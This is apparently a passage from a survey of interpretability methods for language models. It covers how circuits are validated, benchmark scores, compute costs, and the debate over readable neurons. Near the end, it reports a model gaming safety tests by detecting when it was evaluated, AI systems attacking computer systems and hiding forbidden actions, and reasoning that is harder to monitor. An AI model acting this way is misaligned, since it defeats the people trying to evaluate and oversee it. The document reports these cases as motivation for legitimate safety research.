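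Wang and colleagues accounted for backups in their IOI study by allowing other parts to be removed before the part being tested. With B gone, removing A lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5, so A counts as needed. They also removed the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Removing A takes the first circuit from 3.0 to 0.5 but leaves the full model at 3.0, so the circuit lacks the model's backup for A.

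As with DiscoGP's completeness term, the necessity check is more convincing when the model keeps its other abilities. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for the weight changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the model's weights to their values before instruction tuning removed the refusals and left its capabilities largely intact.

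### Random circuits and new prompts

The comparison with chance depends on how the random circuits are drawn. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou and colleagues) compared each of its circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. But the edges in a random set didn't have to connect, and a random 3% of a model's edges will rarely include a working path from input to output, so these sets are easy to beat. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) built its random circuits from complete paths, which makes a fairer comparison.

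New prompts are most useful when they distinguish the proposed mechanism from a simpler one that gives the same answers on the old prompts. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that even the published IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues note.

### Causal scrubbing

The checks so far test which parts belong to a circuit. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, also tests claims about what each part does. It replaces activations that ought to be interchangeable if the explanation is right:

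1. For each part of the circuit, state which property of the prompt its output depends on.
2. Replace that output with its value on a randomly chosen prompt that has the same property. For parts outside the circuit, any prompt will do.
3. Work backwards from the model's output, so that the inputs to each part also come from separately chosen prompts.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives.

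According to the earlier claim, the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit encode where the repeated name first occurred, but not which name it is. To test this, one could replace their output with their output on a sentence about different people in which the repeated name first occurs in the same place. If the model stops answering "Mary", the heads must also carry information that is missing from the explanation.

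The usual score is the share of the loss recovered. If the loss is 0.5 for the intact model, 2.5 when every activation comes from an unrelated prompt, and 0.9 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers (2.5 − 0.9) / (2.5 − 0.5), or 80%.

A vague explanation can score 100%. For example, an explanation claiming that every part of the model depends on the entire prompt permits no replacements, so the model's output doesn't change. A high score is strong evidence for an explanation only if the explanation allowed many replacements. Even then, errors from several replacements can cancel and raise the score.

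### Five statistical tests

Shi and colleagues turned several of these checks into hypothesis tests. Each test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be unlikely under it. They used a significance level of 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Rejecting it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Against the circuit |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Against |
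| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge does, over 90% of the time | Against |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | For |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | For |

The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of the new edges. The path presumably does nothing useful, so removing the edge shows how much the score changes when a circuit loses an unnecessary edge. The test also corrects for the number of edges tested, since some would otherwise fail by chance.

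The first three tests are the strict ones. Two circuits in compiled models, where the correct answer is known, passed all three. The circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
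| Greater-Than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. However, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

The partial necessity results depended on which random edges were used for comparison. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed the test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

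Passing a strict test only means that the data didn't reject the null hypothesis. A circuit could also pass because the test used too few prompts, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

The tests can also miss large differences. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0 on every prompt, while a circuit has 6.0 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The circuit outscores the model half the time, so it passes the equivalence test. Similarly, if removing a circuit leaves a constant logit difference of 2.5, the circuit passes the independence test because the remaining scores don't depend on the full model's, even though the model still does the task. It makes sense to report the size of the differences alongside the test results.

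### CircuitKIT's six checks

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues released CircuitKIT, a software library that runs 13 discovery methods and puts their results through the same checks:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Whether the circuit works when everything outside it has values from a corrupted prompt |
| Ablation | Whether it works when everything outside it is zero or an average |
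| Stability | How much the circuit changes when discovery uses a different sample of prompts |
| Robustness | Whether the score holds after rewording, added distractions or other changes to the prompts |
| Baselines | Whether it beats random circuits, and circuits with the largest weights, of the same size |
| Generalisation | Whether it works on a related task, such as IOI spread over two sentences |

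An optional seventh check repeats discovery and then edits the model with each new circuit, to see whether the edit has a consistent effect.

Patching and ablation both test sufficiency by measuring how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores the circuit recovers. None of the six checks removes the circuit from an otherwise intact model, so the circuit made of heads A and C could do well on all of them. Users need to run the necessity check separately.

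The two sufficiency checks can still disagree sharply. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the last column gives the share of 15 known IOI heads that appear among each method's 15 highest-ranked parts:

| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit (a learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
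| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

The first three methods look identical under patching, but their circuits preserve between 22% and 88% of the score under zero ablation. ACDC scores low partly because every circuit must have the same number of parts, whereas ACDC normally chooses edges and stops at a threshold.

CD-T tracks the relevant part of each activation forward through the model. Its circuit may seem completely different from the published IOI circuit only because the known heads rank below its top 15 parts. Of those 15, 12 are MLP layers, which the published circuit doesn't cover, and its full circuit has many more than 15 parts. At the same setting, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 heads and MLP layers, or 70%.

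When circuits are this large, both their scores and their stability across repeated searches need to be compared with a random baseline. The EAP-IG circuit for IOI scored 7.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size in Llama-3.2-1B, but only 1.2 times as high in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits from repeated searches in six models overlapped by 80–92%, but two random sets that each contain 70% of the parts would overlap by about 54%.

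The most extreme disagreement was for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under zero ablation. The negative score means that the isolated circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests, even more than the full model does with harmless ones. Seth and colleagues report negative scores because rounding them up to zero would make a reversal look like an ordinary failure.

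A good patching score doesn't show that a circuit is useful for changing the model. One study ranked the parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in ten ways, removed 30% of the model according to each ranking, and measured how much accuracy remained on a set of yes-or-no questions. Rankings with better patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78), although the study tested only one model on one task.

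### Many circuits for one copying task

In several cases from the previous sections, repeated searches found different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether such differences mean that the model uses different mechanisms. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model then has to produce the target. The task is always the same, but the words come from one of four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, or from a mixture of all four.

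Researchers ran ACDC three times for each of five conditions in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits passed the basic checks. With any one of them removed, the model got at most 0.44% of prompts right.

The table compares the circuits in three of the models, with overlap measured the same way as for Edge Pruning. The shared core contains the edges found under all five conditions, and band-specific edges are those found under only one.

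| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same band | 0.589 | 0.446 | 0.385 |
| Overlap, different bands | 0.557 | 0.430 | 0.366 |
| Accuracy gained by adding band-specific edges to the core, same band | 30 points | 45 points | 76 points |
| The same, tested on other bands | 28 points | 43 points | 73 points |
| Accuracy gained by adding random edges | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |

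Circuits found for different word-frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from repeated searches within one band. The "band-specific" edges helped almost as much on other bands as on their own, and 87–93% of them appeared in only one of three searches. The differences between the circuits for rare and common words are therefore weak evidence that the model copies them differently.

The shared core recovered less of the circuit's accuracy in larger models, and just 14% in the largest. But edges found under three or more of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The core contains the usual copying mechanism of previous-token and induction heads.

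The researchers also tested the model directly, without using the circuits, by taking the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserting it into another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

A negative result like this could mean the tests can't detect different mechanisms. To rule that out, the researchers trained small transformers that either copied from the prompt or answered from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

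The circuits from different word-frequency bands weren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger. A second task, on subject–verb agreement, supports that explanation, since its rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

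### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can list every circuit in a very small network, but not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that were perfectly accurate.

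They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A single neuron can allow several readings, as in this invented example:

| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Read with a cutoff of 0.5 | Read with a cutoff of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. Both readings fit every input. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

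Starting from an algorithm didn't identify a single mechanism. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 matches in total.

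The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

These 85 circuits only had to pass the sufficiency check, on a task with four possible inputs (plus some noise). Requiring necessity as well, or testing a wider range of inputs, would probably eliminate many of them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem, because a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

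### Unreliable searches or several descriptions

One reading of these results is that discovery methods are unreliable because small differences between samples change which edges narrowly pass the threshold. Researchers then interpret edges that another run would have dropped. The instability of the band-specific edges fits this explanation well. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

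The circuits may instead be different descriptions of one mechanism. If a signal can travel by several routes, a search for a small circuit has to leave some of them out, and different searches may leave out different ones. The transfer between bands supports this reading. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the position that someone who only wants to predict or control the model may not mind having several valid descriptions. Having several matters much more to someone who wants to identify the steps the model performs.

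Both readings are probably right for the copying task. A model could also have two separate mechanisms for one behaviour, which one could test by removing the circuits separately and then together. Removing a copying circuit left almost no accuracy, whereas a complete second mechanism outside that circuit would have preserved some. The model could still have mechanisms that share some edges.

### Benchmark scores for patching and masks

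Knowing the correct circuit in advance removes much of this uncertainty. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, includes the model with a planted IOI circuit mentioned earlier, which follows InterpBench. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the planted circuit above a random edge outside it. On ordinary models, the score is again the average distance from perfect faithfulness.

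| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
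| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

In this comparison, EAP, EAP-IG and node attribution patching use replacement values from matched prompts. Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it is so slow, which may partly explain the poor result. It also measures each edge separately, so it can misjudge edges that matter together. However, the learned mask considers many edges at once and still wasn't consistently better than EAP-IG. In 2025, the evidence therefore slightly favoured gradient estimates over masks.

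In September 2026, a mask method took first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Matryoshka attribution, from Arora and colleagues, had an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns one ranking for circuits of every size:

1. Give every edge a score, starting at 0.
2. At each training step, choose a random number of edges to keep, k.
3. Set each edge's switch to σ(score + c), choosing c so that the switches add up to k.
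4. Run the model with those switches and adjust the scores to raise the logit difference.

Important edges get high scores because they help at many values of k. The method has no separate size penalty to tune and doesn't require training a new mask for each circuit size.

Unlike the distances in the table, the leaderboard score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A circuit that behaves like the full model at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits often have a much larger logit difference than the model, presumably because they leave out parts that work against the right answer. Such a score is useful for finding the parts that promote an answer, but it isn't evidence that the circuits reproduce the model's mechanism.

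Arora and colleagues point out this flaw, and also that the area gives most of its weight to large circuits. Circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer are the easiest to interpret, but they account for less than 1% of the range of sizes. A random ranking gains about 0.25 merely because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes the whole model.

The same paper proposes a second measure, compactness, which uses accuracy instead of the logit difference and spaces circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Circuits between 0.1% and 1% of the model therefore count for a third of the score, and circuits get no extra credit for exceeding the full model's logit difference. The paper's method also does well on this measure. But a mask can reach high accuracy by combining parts that the model normally uses for something else, as the circuits for a nonsense task showed. A high compactness score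 still needs support from the necessity check and from predictions about the full model.

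## What the methods cost and how far they scale

Running the model takes most of the compute these methods use, so counting runs is a simple way to compare them. For example, a researcher might study GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, using five datasets of 1,000 prompts each.

### Counting runs for GPT-2 small

Removing each part in turn means running 5,000 prompts 156 times, which makes 780,000 prompt runs, plus 5,000 runs of the intact model for comparison. Smaller units multiply the count:

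| What the researcher removes | Number | Prompt runs | Ideal time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 | 780,000 | 27 seconds |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 51 million | 30 minutes |
| Edges | 32,000 | 160 million | 1.5 hours |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 184 million | 1.8 hours |
| Single weights, without embeddings | 85 million | 425 billion | 171 days |

The last column assumes 14-token prompts (the length of the running example), two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a GPU that performs 100 trillion operations a second. Texts that fill GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens would take at least 73 times as long, which is about half an hour for heads and MLP layers and 34 years for single weights.

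Real experiments are much slower than this. In the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, ACDC took 5.2 hours on 200 prompts. Testing 32,000 edges on 200 prompts takes 6.4 million prompt runs, which the ideal GPU would finish in about four minutes. A small model on a small batch leaves most of a GPU idle, and tracking edges separately adds work. ACDC also has to test edges in order because each decision depends on the earlier ones, whereas tests that each remove a single part can be split between machines.

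Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many parts are tested. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, 5,000 pairs take the equivalent of 20,000 forward passes, about a fortieth of what it takes to remove the 156 parts one at a time. Ordinary text has no natural contrast prompt, but attribution patching can estimate the effect of mean ablation instead. This takes a similar number of passes, because the extra forward pass collects the averages.

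The number of units hardly affects the compute needed. The same passes give estimates for edges, although multiplying out 32,000 scores takes some extra time. They also give estimates for single weights, because the estimated effect of zeroing a weight is minus the weight times its gradient. The usual estimate that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes already includes these gradients. Software normally sums the gradients over a batch, which is enough to estimate a weight's average effect. Estimating the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, requires a separate gradient for each prompt.

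A sensible compromise is to estimate every component's effect and then measure the top candidates exactly. Measuring the top 30 heads and MLP layers adds 150,000 runs, for a total of about 170,000, or 22% of the full count. On IOI, a list of 30 would have included head 4.11, which ranked 27th among the heads by estimated effect.

### Costs that recur and costs that don't

Each run above is specific to a behaviour and dataset, so a new behaviour requires a new run. This is also true of learned masks, but their running time depends much less on the number of prompts. When Bhaskar and colleagues went from 200 prompts to 100,000, the time for Edge Pruning rose from 46 minutes to 51, while the time for edge attribution patching, the "fast approximation", rose from 21 seconds to 3.4 hours.

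At that rate, masks for five behaviours would take about four hours. Running each search three times, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend, brings the total to over 12 hours. Tuning can take far more compute than the final search. The OpenAI researchers who trained sparse models ran their mask search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

Other methods charge most of their price at the start:

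| Approach | One-off cost | Cost for each new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, patching and attribution patching | None | The runs counted above |
| Learned mask on edges | None | 46–51 minutes in GPT-2 small, before tuning |
| Transcoders | Training a substitute for every MLP layer | Tracing which features matter |
| Parameter decomposition | Training the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance | Tracing them, or a new search for each prediction |
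| Training with few nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for a dense model of similar ability | A mask search, usually with tuning |

For VPD, each training step runs both the model and the much larger network that predicts importance, and the adversarial masks need further passes.

If a dense model takes one day to train, a sparse model of similar ability takes between 100 days and almost three years on the same hardware. Starting from an existing model takes much less training. Yan and colleagues' factored GPT-2 small needed less than 1% of the tokens that they used to train a comparable sparse model from scratch.

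A decomposition that takes a long time to train can still save time overall if it makes later searches faster. As a hypothetical example, if training takes 500 hours and cuts each search from 50 minutes to 5, the time saved exceeds the training time after 667 behaviours, at one search per behaviour. Few researchers study that many, but a company that wants to monitor one model for a year might.

### The largest models so far

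These are some of the largest models on which researchers have used each method:

| Method | Model size | Study |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.4 billion parameters | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Path patching, after discarding heads | 7 billion | Andersen and colleagues |
| Removing directions from weight matrices | 7 billion | Merullo and colleagues |
| Training attention to be sparse | 7 billion | Draye and colleagues |
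| Parameter decomposition | 8 billion | *Weights Read and Write Features* |
| Exact changes to chosen neurons | 9 billion | Ahmad and colleagues |
| Attribution patching | 9 billion | Zhang and Wang |
| Learned mask on edges | 13 billion | Bhaskar and colleagues |

Models trained with few nonzero weights are far smaller, with a practical limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights for readable circuits.

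The computation needed for an edge-by-edge search grows quickly with model size because larger models have more edges and each run takes more computation. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 105 times as much computation, so testing every edge on the same number of prompts would take nearly 13,000 times as much. The gradient passes for attribution patching would take only about 105 times as much.

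Running a method on a large model is also easier than understanding the result. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of their CodeLlama circuits.

### The argument that ordinary neurons are enough

Researchers train transcoders and decompositions because they believe that a model's own neurons are too tangled to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. If so, they would not need to train a second model.

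Part of that evidence came from Cammarata's own earlier work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so the network seemed to have packed two unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In another famous case, the network seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined that circuit and found that no later neuron uses the combination.

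Cammarata also retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and in larger ones they split into particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that an image classifier can avoid neurons that mix several concepts, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than kinds of object.

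For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

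Better tools and models probably explain some of that jump, but a looser definition of "one job" might too. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as growth of a single job. The essay concedes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing, and it calls itself a working hypothesis.

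### What Goodfire measured

The companion paper has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In place of one large MLP, each layer of such a model has many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers found that:

- Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.
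- Most neurons had a single function, or one function that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.
- Written descriptions of neurons, which AI agents produced by running experiments, let a judge model tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- In the range where a neuron is highly active, activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that such a simulation could possibly undo after the neuron's removal.

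Random text is an easy comparison because even a description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. The simulation result is better evidence because it tests whether the description predicts the activations that affect the model's loss. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means the simulation from the description undid about 0.006.

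A 2.9% rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself, and it may also be larger than it sounds. In the small model from the VPD study, the same percentage rise would take the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79, equivalent to losing between 18% and 73% of the training compute. The conversion would be different for a 35-billion-parameter model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in November by looking at neurons' outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" for both, since the tool is John the Ripper and the author is the apostle John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time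 or less. Circuits can still be large when their neurons are readable, because they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

The argument also applies only to MLP neurons. In IOI, the best-understood steps are in attention heads, which find "Mary" and move the name to the end of the sentence. Even if everything Goodfire reports is correct, researchers still have to choose units for those steps. Producing the descriptions also takes work, since agents have to run experiments on each neuron, but anyone can reuse them for later behaviours.

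### More neurons in larger models

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals.

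The most detailed reply came on November 28 from a group that tested Goodfire's measure of sparsity on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, describe it, they fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token:

| Family of models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
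|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed to preserve a model's predictions in general fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so larger models are sparser by Goodfire's measure. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number a researcher would have to examine still rose about twentyfold. Explaining a specific preference, such as "Mary" over "John", could take far fewer neurons.

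The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always active, in addition to the experts the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert intact and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Including the shared expert's neurons in both numbers raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

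They also found that a router can make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

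Removing many neurons at once can also hide errors that cancel each other out, as the adversarial tests of parameter decomposition showed. Goodfire's test zeroes 3,776 of a layer's 4,096 neurons together, so the low loss doesn't show that each weak activation is unimportant. A commenter on Drori's post recommended adversarial removals for pruned circuits. These would be a useful check here too, provided the attack can't succeed just by selecting neurons whose noise has the same sign and adds up.

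### Two teams change their priorities

During this argument, two of the largest interpretability teams were putting less effort into full explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on December 1, 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper says that progress towards complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. Nanda and Conmy, who had helped develop attribution patching and ACDC, co-wrote it.

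Several of their reasons are problems circuit researchers face directly. Superposition can spread across layers, and self-repair makes the results of removing a part hard to interpret. Networks trained to rewrite activations as readable features still make substantial errors, with no sign that these will go away. There had been some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that they would become cheap enough for frontier use. Current models also work through long chains of reasoning and repeated tool calls, so a circuit for one next-token prediction covers only a tiny part of what they do.

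Their main example of a better use of time came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at detecting when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split activations into readable features, did no better despite years of research.

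Google DeepMind's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several. It asks researchers to judge the approach by what it lets them do, not by how closely a substitute reproduces the model's activations. In the comments, one reader objected that the most important discoveries rarely have a predictable use, and that Newton or Darwin could not have planned for one. Another said that the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable for years.

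Anthropic's team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main focus had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's case depends heavily on new demand. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Reading a model's text may therefore catch fewer problems, so monitoring its activations becomes more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to each incident.

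### When to pay for a full circuit

Many of these uses don't need a circuit, because a monitor only has to detect a problem reliably and a steering vector only has to change behaviour without much damage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that even untrained neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind advises trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and moving on to complicated ones only when those fail.

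Finding a full circuit is more worthwhile when two explanations predict the same behaviour on the available prompts but different behaviour elsewhere. The bracket-counting circuit was worth finding because it predicted that the model would fail on long lists, which its scores on ordinary prompts would not have shown.

Unlearning, or training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, raises the same kind of question. A low test score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge, and looking at individual neurons helped show how. They needed to understand only enough of the mechanism to distinguish forgetting from hiding, not a complete circuit for the model.
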